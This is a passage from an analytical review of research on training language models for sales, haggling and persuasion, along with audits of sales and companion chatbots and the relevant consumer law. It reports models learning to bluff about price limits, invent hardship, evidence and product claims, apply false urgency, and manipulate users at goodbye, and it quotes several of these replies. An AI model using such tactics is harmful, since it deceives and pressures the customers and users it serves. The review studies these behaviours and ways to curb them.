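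OpenAI's training service refused to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Its safeguards therefore did not block the kind of training that the donation and sales systems in this report use.

### Bluffing over the price of bread

A seller that haggles can also lie about the lowest price it would accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargain over cheap groceries. The seller can always sell on the open market for a price v_S, and the buyer can always buy there for a higher price v_B. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint p. The seller gains p − v_S and the buyer gains v_B − p. If v_S is $1 and v_B is $2, a trade at $1.50 gives each a gain of $0.50.

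GPT-5.2 was given both limits and rated honesty in each conversation from 0 to 4. A trader scores 0 for an outright lie about its limit, 1 for misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 for withholding its limit without misleading anyone. The researchers first tested five models without additional training. When a model had both limits and the other side had only its own, the model's average honesty was between 1.0 and 1.3.

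In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 is selling a loaf of bread and would accept as little as $1.32. It tells the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and later that it can't go below $2.30. The buyer pays $2.30. The prompt did not tell the models to be honest, and many people regard bluffing about one's limit as a normal part of haggling. Such a bluff is less dishonest than inventing a product feature, because buyers expect sellers to ask for more than their minimum.

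Bluffing gave the untrained sellers no advantage. Even when the seller knew both limits, the buyer received between 58% and 70% of the available gain. Sellers tended to give in to buyers who knew less than they did.

### Training a haggler on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as a seller against an untrained buyer. The reward was the seller's share of the available gain,

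(p − v_S) / (v_B − v_S)

or zero if there was no deal. They used GRPO and a related algorithm, CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently. During training, the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own. The table shows how the results changed from the untrained model, both in that situation and when neither side knew the other's limit. Prices and profits are shares of the available gain.

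| Change after training | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows both limits** | | |
| Price when there is a deal | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's honesty (0 to 4) | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Seller's average profit | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| **Neither knows the other's limit** | | |
| Price when there is a deal | +0.48 | +0.49 |
| Seller's honesty (0 to 4) | −0.74 | −0.85 |
| Seller's average profit | −0.10 | −0.28 |

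The trained sellers charged much more but made fewer deals. In the situation they had trained for, the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO, but the higher prices made up for the lost deals. When the sellers did not know the buyer's limit, the higher prices were not enough, and they earned less than before training. The drop in honesty carried over to this situation and was largest there.

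The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers would typically have done better on the open market. This result reflects the untrained buyer's behavior as much as the seller's, since a buyer who knows that another shop charges less can walk away.

The researchers also trained a buyer on its own share of the gain when only the buyer knew both limits. Prices fell by about 0.45, and the buyer's average profit rose by 0.34 with GRPO and 0.37 with CISPO, more than the sellers had gained. The buyer's honesty fell by about 0.35 points, less than the sellers' had. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, the sellers again became less honest, and the two sides together gained less in most settings because they closed fewer deals.

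It is less clear that the trained models lied more. In one example, the untrained model, selling salt to a buyer whose limit was $6.17, wrote that it was "happy to offer a fair price" and quoted $5.50. The model trained in both roles wrote that it was looking for "a fair price that benefits both parties" and quoted $7.00, and the salt sold for $6.50, above the buyer's limit. The judge gave the untrained model 2 for honesty and the trained model 0, although their wording was almost the same.

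Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the language stayed bland while the offers became more extreme. Calling $7.00 fair may well be misleading when the buyer can get the salt elsewhere for $6.17. But the lower scores could partly reflect the judge's disapproval of high prices rather than a change in what the models say. To check, the researchers could have the judge rate the trained seller's messages with the untrained seller's prices substituted in. They also trained only one model, with its written reasoning switched off, so a model that can plan its bluffs in writing might learn something different.

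### Tearful buyers and false deadlines

Long and colleagues optimised a buyer's emotions without changing any model's weights. Their method, EvoEmo, uses a table of probabilities for moving between seven emotional states, such as from sadness to anger. Before each message, the software draws an emotion from the table and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The reward for a successful deal is proportional to

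savings / (1 + log(number of rounds))

and a failed negotiation earns nothing. An evolutionary algorithm tests 20 tables, keeps the best quarter, and combines and randomly alters tables to produce new ones. In one test, the buyer's average savings rose from 11% after one generation to 42% after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%.

In the example conversations, some buyers apply strong emotional pressure. One buyer with a target price of $2,700 for a used car says that $2,000 is "literally all I have left after my medical bills", cries, and then agrees to pay $2,500. The invented medical bills pressure the seller to feel guilty about asking for more. The prompt had told the buyer to "use emotional tactics to influence seller", so this behaviour did not require optimisation. The models also lose track of the negotiation. In the same conversation,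 the buyer writes some of the seller's lines, settles on $2,450 with itself, and then thanks the seller for agreeing to $2,500.

Sellers also pressured buyers. Some threatened to raise the price if the buyer did not commit within five rounds, or offered a discount only to buyers who decided immediately. These deadlines were meant to hurry the buyer, and nothing outside the conversation required them. The threat was not necessarily a lie, because a seller can raise its price later. Other sellers made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

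Long and colleagues write that the sellers learned these tactics through EvoEmo's optimisation, but their experimental design makes this unlikely. The algorithm changed only the buyer's emotions, and the reward fell as the price rose, so it would have favoured buyers who got sellers to concede. A more plausible cause is the seller's prompt, which included an instruction to sell "at the highest possible price" and the promise of a 10% commission on the profit. As Long and colleagues point out, language models have also been trained on many sales pitches with limited-time offers.

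The paper does not report how often sellers used false urgency, or whether they used it more with optimised buyers than with ordinary ones. The examples show that current models can readily use such tactics when they have a reason to sell, but they do not show that training on sales makes the tactics more common.

### Learning which buyer to ask

A seller can also earn more by finding the customers who value its products most, without being more deceptive. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to sell three similar products to three simulated buyers. Each buyer had a private value for each product and could buy only one. The seller could send seven messages in total, so it had to choose whom to talk to and which products to offer.

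The reward was the margin the seller earned as a share of the total possible margin, which is the difference between list price and cost summed over all three products. Breaking a rule ended the episode with a reward of −1. The rules prohibited things a computer can check for, such as quoting a price below cost, offering a product that was no longer available, or writing in the wrong format.

| | Before training | After training |
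|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.329 | +0.407 |
| Episodes with a broken rule | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Share of possible margin earned, without a broken rule | 18.4% | 42.5% |
| Products sold | 66.2% | 64.7% |
| Sold products that went to the buyer who valued them most | 54.4% | 68.7% |

Much of the increase in reward came from following the rules. If the seller had broken rules in only 1.3% of episodes but sold no better than before, its average reward would have risen to about 0.17. That rise is roughly two thirds of the total improvement.

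The rest came from better selling. The trained model turned down low offers, quoted prices close to the list price, and offered more products to the buyers who valued them most. It earned a larger share of the margin than GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (31.5%), which sold more products but at lower prices. The trained model was not directly rewarded for matching products to buyers, but it learned to do so because this led to more profitable sales.

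The study's six measures track the reward, completed sales, broken rules, profit and two aspects of matching, but not honesty. A seller could invent a rival buyer or exaggerate a product's features, and this would change the measures only through its effect on the sale. In a conversation that Liu and colleagues print, the trained seller rejects $40 for a video recorder because that is below its cost. This is true, since the recorder cost the seller $42.07. One honest statement is no evidence about the rest of the conversations, but checking the existing transcripts for false claims could provide some.

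Two features of the design may have made some kinds of exploitation less rewarding. Buyers could see the products' descriptions and list prices, so they could check the seller's claims. The reward also stopped increasing at the list price, so the seller gained nothing by charging more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' reward had no such limit, and one of their sellers learned to push prices above what the goods were worth to the buyer.

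The sharp fall in broken rules, mostly within the first 15 training steps, also shows that a model can learn constraints quickly while it trains for profit. A penalty for dishonesty might not work as well, because a misleading claim is much harder to detect than a price below cost.

### Did training or prompting produce the tactics?

In these studies, prompts were enough to produce most of the questionable tactics. Training made some of them more common, but only two of the studies measured that effect.

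| Study | Tactics | Present without training? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moloch’s Bargain* | Misleading product claims | Yes, in about 1% to 2% of pitches | Small increase |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Bluffs about price limits | Yes, often | Lower honesty scores and much higher prices |
| Long and colleagues | Invented hardship, deadlines, false claims about demand | Yes, from prompted models | Unknown, as there are no counts |
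| Liu and colleagues | Turning down low offers, finding the best buyer | To some extent | Large increase, with honesty not measured |

How dishonest the models are before training seems to depend heavily on the situation. El and Zou's models had a full product description and were told to stick to it, and the judge flagged few of their pitches. Yang and colleagues' untrained merchants fabricated far more under competitive pressure, despite similar instructions. Hagglers had a secret limit that they could profit from hiding, and no instruction to be honest about it.

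The increases during training were also far smaller in El and Zou's sales experiments than in the courtroom experiment, where fabricated claims rose roughly sixfold. El and Zou trained their sellers once on the winning pitch from each pair, while the courtroom persuaders went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A stubborn juror also kept asking for more proof, whereas a shopper choosing between two watch cases may be content with a list of real features. The courtroom judge counted individual inventions, while the sales judge flagged whole pitches. A fairer comparison would train a seller for 100 steps on the same product descriptions, with and without the instruction to be truthful, and count every claim that the descriptions don't support.

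## What do sales chatbots do with real customers?

Chatbots can increase sales. The largest audit covered here found few false claims and very little pressure, but it was run by the company that makes the chatbot. The clearest independent evidence of manipulation comes from companion apps, which try to keep users talking.

### A trial on 100 websites

Javo is a sales chatbot from the Israeli company AISO Boost. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites, including those of furniture shops, hotels and language schools, from May to September 2026. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, no chatbot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or, on 20 sites, the site's own sales staff.

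The company first trained the open model Qwen3-32B to reproduce sellers' replies from real commercial conversations. It then used preference optimisation on 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply was followed by progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other was followed by the customer stalling or leaving. This works much like an outcome reward, because a false claim followed by a booking would count as the better reply.

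Another 34,000 examples taught Javo constraints. It was not to offer discounts outside the site's policy or make claims that were not in its catalogue, and it had to admit to being an AI and hand over to a person when asked.

In the table, conversion is the share of visitors who bought, booked or became a promising sales lead.

| Outcome | Javo compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
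| Revenue per visitor | No chatbot | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| Revenue per visitor | GPT-5.2 | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Conversion among visitors who chatted | GPT-5.2 | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Conversion among visitors who chatted | Human staff | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

A conversation with Javo cost about 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for one with human staff, so sites have a strong incentive to use it even if it sells no more than people do.

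Javo may have sold more than GPT-5.2 through ordinary good salesmanship. It asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and proposed a concrete next step in 88%, compared with 68%. The trial did not vary these behaviours separately, so it doesn't show whether they caused the extra sales.

### How far to trust the results

Tannenbaum founded the company and is its chief executive. The paper claims no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval, although one appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan".

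The paper also gives two standards for deciding that Javo is not meaningfully worse than human staff. The plan allows a conversion shortfall of up to 10%, while the results use 7%. The interval in the table meets both, so the conclusion is the same either way, but it is unclear which standard the company chose in advance.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If revenue was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot, and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, then the GPT-5.2 chatbot must have reduced revenue by about 6%. Tannenbaum does not discuss this. Only about 8% of visitors chatted, and the rest saw the same site whichever chatbot they were assigned. For a 21.6% advantage among the visitors who chatted to raise total revenue by 16.9%, those visitors would have to account for nearly four fifths of revenue, unless Javo also sold larger orders. The paper gives no order values. Tannenbaum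 had expected a difference of only 1% to 4%.

### What the constraint examples changed

The company also tested different versions of the model offline. The sales score, from 0 to 10, comes from SalesLLM, a test with simulated customers. The policy score is the percentage of tasks passed in the retail part of τ-bench, which tests whether a chatbot can handle customers' requests while following a shop's rules.

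| Version | Sales score | Policy tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained only to reproduce sellers' replies | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without the constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training (Javo) | 7.01 | 73% |

Without the constraint examples, training made the model better at selling but worse at following policy than before. Adding them raised the policy score by 15 points and lowered the sales score by only 0.12. The 95% interval for Javo's sales score runs from 6.87 to 7.15, so the examples may not have reduced sales ability.

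This suggests that a developer can prevent some of the damage from training on sales without giving up much. But a chatbot can follow a shop's refund policy and still be dishonest, and τ-bench does not measure false claims about products or pressure to buy. The company did not give real customers the version without constraint examples, so the trial can't show how much those examples improved the chatbot's conduct with customers.

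### What the audit could miss

Human auditors read 2,000 conversations from each chatbot without knowing which was which. They also read conversations that monitoring software or customers had flagged. They found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's, and prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% and 0.05%, respectively.

The percentages for pressure represent very few replies. The median Javo conversation had eight messages. If the chatbot wrote half of them, the random sample contained about 8,000 of its replies, including roughly 12 unsupported claims and one pressure tactic. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives about 34 unsupported claims and three pressure tactics. The difference in unsupported claims is probably real, but the difference in pressure tactics could easily be due to chance.

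Both chatbots also had the same output filters. Before the customer saw a reply, software checked its prices, discounts and policy statements against the site's data. The company also filtered out false scarcity, false urgency and invented reviews. The filters alone can't explain why Javo did better than GPT-5.2, but they may explain much of why both error rates were so low. Tannenbaum does not report how many replies the filters blocked. A model that constantly tried to invent discounts would look honest in this audit if the filter caught them all, so the audit is better evidence about the finished product than about what the model learned.

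Several kinds of manipulation could also pass the audit:

- **Exaggerations in the catalogue.** The auditors checked claims against the site's own data, so a claim the shop had already exaggerated would count as supported.
- **Selective truth.** A chatbot could describe only a product's advantages without making an unsupported claim.
- **Emotional pressure.** The reported category covers false scarcity, false urgency and invented popularity. It does not cover guilt or flattery.
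- **Persistence.** The auditors had a label for pushing again after a clear refusal, but the paper gives no results for it.

The results after the sale are more reassuring. Customers returned 4.0% of orders in the Javo group and 4.1% in the group without a chatbot, and complaints were slightly less common with Javo. But returns and complaints reveal only the problems that customers notice and think are worth acting on.

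### Selling more by answering questions

A chatbot can also increase sales simply by being available. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied 44,614 customers who contacted a large international shopping platform with questions before buying. The platform randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to its usual automatic message, which said customer service was unavailable.

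The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. The share of customers who bought something rose by 21.7%, while the average amount spent by each buyer did not change significantly. Some of this gain may come from customers' frustration with the automatic message. In further comparisons, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. A chatbot that could pass customers to a person sold 11.5% more than human agents alone, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

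The return rate did not change significantly, and the share of positive reviews rose slightly. Fang and colleagues note that returns can understate dissatisfaction if sending a product back is costly. The platform did not give them the conversations, so they could not check whether the chatbot had made false claims, nor could they separate the effect of information from the effect of persuasion. One author worked for the platform and two consulted for it.

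### What sales benchmarks score

Developers often test sales chatbots on benchmarks with simulated customers. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SalesLLM, the benchmark on which Javo scored 7.01. Half of a chatbot's score is the simulated customer's interest in buying at the end of the conversation. The other half is a language model's rating of the chatbot's progress, such as getting a commitment, agreeing on a next step or resolving an objection.

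Neither half depends directly on whether the seller's claims are true. The judge's instructions list over-promising as a fault, but the published version includes only the seller's goal and the conversation, not the product description needed to check a claim.

In one example, DeepSeek's model is selling running shoes and tells the customer, "We have your size in stock," though the customer has not mentioned a size in the published excerpt. The conversation scores 8.5, and Su and colleagues describe the model's invented details as "beneficial hallucinations". GPT-4o, which asks questions but never suggests placing an order, scores 4.2. Su and colleagues found that sellers sometimes invented discounts, despite instructions to follow their guidelines.

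Pressure can lower the score if the customer resists it. In another example, a simulated customer says they will think about buying a fitness tracker. The seller contacts them again with a limited-time discount, says that other hesitant customers were happy with it and warns that stock is limited. The customer asks the seller to stop, and the score falls from 4.74 to 3.80. The simulated customer was trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowdworkers. According to Su and colleagues, GPT-4o tends to respond politely to the same pressure, which hides the harm it does to the sale. A developer who trained against GPT-4o could therefore reward pressure that would drive real customers away, though even a realistic customer would lower the score only when the pressure fails.

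*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests sellers of Samsung phones against 12 types of reluctant buyer. It mainly measures how often the buyer agrees to purchase, how consistently the buyer resists, and how often the buyer slips into helping the seller. Software counts a sale when the buyer uses a phrase such as "okay send the link". One of the seller profiles relies on authority and urgency, and the benchmark records a Sales Pressure Index for every conversation, but Teja and colleagues do not report the index results.

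### A 43% increase without conversion rates

Nandakishor (2025), in *SalesRLAgent*, claims that a system that coaches human salespeople increased conversion by 43.2%. The system estimates how likely the customer is to buy and offers advice during the conversation. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for accurate predictions rather than for sales. It was trained on 1.2 million conversations written by GPT-4o, with no real sales data.

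The 43.2% figure comes from a 90-day trial with 217 salespeople and 12,433 conversations. Nandakishor, who works for the company that developed the system, does not give the conversion rates in the two groups, the size of each group or a margin of error. The figure could therefore mean a rise from 2% to 2.9% or from 30% to 43%. The trial also did not measure whether the coached salespeople told customers the truth. It is weak evidence that the system increases sales, and it does not show how a chatbot behaves when it is rewarded for making sales.

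### Recommendations and sponsored products

Independent researchers can audit public chatbots without a company's cooperation. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues submitted 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews in September 2026, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended a product or brand, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

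A personal recommendation may sound more trustworthy than a list of options, even though the chatbot has never used the phone it recommends. The systems often recommended different products when the researchers repeated a question, so a confident pick may not reflect a stable judgement. OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Their figures describe how the systems present recommendations, not whether advertisers influenced them.

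Language models can readily favour sponsors in experiments. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. A user request of about 30 tokens removed the sponsorship effect in every model, except for harmful sponsored products, which the paper singles out as important for policy. Such a request also protects only people who suspect a bias and know what to ask for.

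Neither study measured upselling or false scarcity by chatbots on shops' own websites, so neither can confirm the low rates of pressure that Tannenbaum reports.

### Guilt and curiosity when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people use them for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play users of six such apps. After a short conversation, the software said goodbye and recorded the chatbot's reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and labelled the manipulative ones themselves.

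| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot or hinted at something the user would miss. Flourish, which had no manipulative replies, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose).

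The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
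| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every type of manipulative reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra time. In a later experiment, these tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others.

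A reward for time spent or messages sent would therefore favour the "one more thing" reply, even when the chatbot has nothing useful to add. The audit does not show that the companies used such a reward. The replies could also come from the apps' instructions, from the characters that users create or from romantic fiction in the training data.

### What the law forbids

The laws in force in December 2026 restrict what a chatbot may do to customers, whether its behaviour comes from a reward, a prompt or a human script. They do not ban training a chatbot on sales.

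Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

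The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, as well as those designed to do so. A company can't necessarily avoid it by saying that it rewarded only sales and never asked for manipulation. But the ban also requires significant harm, which probably excludes most everyday sales tricks. Inventing a feature to sell a watch case would rarely meet that requirement, though deceiving someone into a ruinous investment could.

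The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers ordinary sales more directly and does not require significant harm. It bans misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, as well as harassment, coercion and undue influence. Some practices are always illegal, including:

- falsely saying that an offer is available only for a very limited time, to make the customer decide immediately
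- sending persistent and unwanted sales messages
- telling customers that the seller's job or livelihood depends on the purchase
- posting fake customer reviews

The European Commission's guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as a possible consumer decision, so the directive may also apply to a companion app that manipulates people into staying. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which gives it additional duties that include dealing with systemic risks to consumers and undergoing independent audits.

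In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to. Invented discounts, false claims of scarcity and undisclosed advertising can all be deceptive. A 2024 FTC rule also prohibits fake reviews and testimonials, including those written by AI.

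Sales pressure is harder to challenge under US law when it involves no false or misleading claim. The FTC generally has to show that the practice is unfair. To be unfair, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh that injury. A chatbot that asks for a sale three times after a customer refuses may be unpleasant without meeting that test. In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots by ordering seven companies to provide information, including how they make money from keeping users engaged and how they limit harm to children. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

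## Can truthfulness be built into the training?

Truthfulness can be built into the training to some extent. In the courtroom experiment, penalizing forbidden tactics cut their number by more than half, but persuasiveness improved less than it did without the penalty. Instructions and honest examples helped at first, but their effect faded once training rewarded only a change of belief. None of these methods reliably stops a persuader from misleading people with true statements.

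### Supplying the facts

One early approach was to give the chatbot facts so that it would not have to make them up. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, built a donation chatbot from three parts:

- When the listener asks a factual question, software finds the most similar question in the PersuasionForGood conversations and retrieves the answer that a human persuader gave.
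- Blender Bot 2.0, a general chatbot that can search the internet, responds to the listener's comments.
- A third model, BART, adds a message that uses the next strategy on a fixed list, such as an emotional appeal.

In the test, 108 students on a language-processing course talked either to this chatbot or to BART alone, which tended to ignore questions such as who founded the charity. On scales from 1 to 5, students rated the combined chatbot as more competent (3.00 against 2.53) and more confident (3.72 against 3.35). They also rated it as slightly more persuasive (2.72 against 2.63) and less dishonest (1.91 against 2.14), but neither of these differences was statistically significant. The ratings measure students' impressions, not the accuracy of the chatbot's claims.

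The retrieved answers could be only as accurate as what the human persuaders had written. Retrieval also didn't address the rest of the script, which still included a personal story and a promise to donate, so a chatbot could describe the charity's work correctly and still make a false claim about itself.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Salesman*, combined retrieval with a different kind of reward. Their telemarketing chatbot learns through GRPO, but the reward depends on how well it matches an expert's reply, not on whether the customer buys. The main part is

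log π(reasoning | context) + log π(expert's reply | context, reasoning)

where π is the probability the model gives to a text. The first term favours fluent reasoning, and the second favours reasoning that makes the expert's reply more likely. Smaller terms reward the right format, a similar length and a similar meaning. An invented discount therefore earns little unless the expert offered one too. During a call, the chatbot also receives a suggested reply from a library of scripts, which the researchers compiled from successful calls.

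GPT-4 used reference information to rate the chatbot's factual correctness from 1 to 10. The score rose from 6.44 to 7.87 for what the researchers call business analysis, but only from 3.92 to 4.65 for handling objections. A version trained only to imitate the example conversations scored 4.64 for objections. Low accuracy here is worrying because a seller has most reason to stretch the truth when a customer is hesitating. The simpler versions also lacked the scripts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scripts from that of the reward.

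Thirty sales professionals then played customers and preferred the full system to the original model in 88.5% of comparisons. They judged persuasiveness and professionalism, and may not have noticed false claims about products they didn't know.

### Telling a persuader to be accurate

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs provide the best evidence from human participants of how accuracy instructions affect persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

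*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when GPT-4 was told to inform people rather than persuade them. It became much smaller only when GPT-4 had to persuade them without evidence or reasoning. In this case, a developer could drop the goal of persuasion and lose little of the effect. But the facts supported GPT-4's position, which is not true of every sales pitch.

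*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) appears to be an earlier report of the experiments described above in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Another language model with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

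| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, arguing for the theory | Belief change, arguing against | Accuracy, for | Accuracy, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, with the accuracy instruction | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The instruction had little effect on arguments against conspiracy theories but greatly weakened arguments for them, partly because the model sometimes changed sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so. It often began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

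In the other 85%, the instruction probably reduced the effect by about a third. Costello and colleagues report that the effect was 67% smaller than with standard GPT-4o, but the overall average of 4.8 implies that belief rose by about 8 points in these conversations, roughly two thirds of the 11.9 with standard GPT-4o. The 67% therefore seems to be the share of the effect that remained.

Models may also concede in other settings when they have to defend a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that concessions were much more common when the persuader had to argue for a false answer. The truth was more persuasive in an exploratory analysis of each person's first trial, but the planned analysis of final trials found limited evidence of this. A reward for changing people's minds would encourage honesty if people strongly resisted false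 claims, but these results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on that resistance.

In these experiments, the researchers did not train GPT-4o on its success, so no reward worked against the instruction. El and Zou did train their sellers, with an instruction to stay true to the product description, but misleading pitches still became slightly more common.

### Instructions and clean examples during training

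Wei and colleagues tested how well models still follow such instructions after training. They gave the courtroom persuader a list of all 42 strategies, with definitions, and told it never to use the 11 misaligned ones. They also trained some models on 614 example conversations in which the auditor had found no forbidden tactics. The examples came from either the untrained persuader or a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

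The table shows how much these measures reduced the number of forbidden tactics per conversation before reinforcement learning began.

| Preparation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| List of strategies | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| List and the model's own clean examples | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | 45.1% | 16.4% |

When the models were then trained for 100 steps with a reward only for shifting beliefs, they quickly returned to the forbidden tactics. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of these tactics than the original models did at the same stage of training.

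In one conversation, the defendant is Samuel Harvey, a horse dealer accused of assaulting an attorney on November 3, 1849. In its written reasoning before the last round, Qwen3-4B lists the legitimate strategies it will use and commits to "No false claims or misrepresentation." In the argument that follows, it presents a letter from the attorney's secretary dated November 1, which it describes as a week before the assault. It also claims that someone checked the letter against estate records. The evidence doesn't include the date or mention any such check.

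The drift term helps explain why a better start makes so little difference. As described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies a tactic's original odds by e^(r/β), where r is here the extra reward the tactic brings. With the drift weight β of 0.01 that Wei and colleagues used, an extra reward of just 0.05 multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 150. A model that used the tactic in 10% of conversations would end up using it in 94%. If clean examples had first cut the 10% to 5.5%, the final figure would still be 90%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real training stops well short of the ideal policy and GRPO rescales the rewards.

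### A penalty for each forbidden tactic

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward itself:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f − 0.3 · Σ x_k

As before, μ₃ − μ₀ is the belief shift and r_f is the bonus for correct formatting. For each of the 11 forbidden tactics, x_k is 1 if the judge finds the tactic in the conversation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a persuader raises the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 by inventing a witness and dictating the verdict. Before any formatting bonus, the reward is the 0.8 gain minus a 0.6 penalty, or 0.2. An honest argument that raises the belief only to 0.5 earns 0.4, so training now favours the honest argument.

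After 200 steps with the penalty, the results were as follows. Both columns appear to compare the models with their own starting points.

| Model and preparation | Fall in forbidden tactics | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, list of strategies | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, list of strategies | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, list and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, list and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

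The persuaders still became more convincing, but much less so than with the original reward, which had raised belief shift by about 75% for Qwen3-4B and 130% for Qwen3-8B in half as many steps. Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the models trying too few effective honest strategies. That would also explain why examples from a stronger model helped, since training can reinforce a good honest argument only if the model sometimes produces one. The model's own examples gave no lasting advantage, perhaps because they contained only what it could already do.

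With GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty, the small models balanced persuasion with avoiding forbidden tactics about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, and the reductions in forbidden tactics carried over to the house-viewing and nutrition tasks. Javo's developers also found that constraint examples helped it follow its policies better, with little loss in sales.

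In the trial over the sailor's stolen clothes, Qwen3-4B without the penalty invented a written confession. The version trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples relied on the real evidence: the clothes under the bed, the men's denials and the locked room. The juror's belief in guilt rose from 0.1 to 0.35 after the first round and 0.82 after the second.

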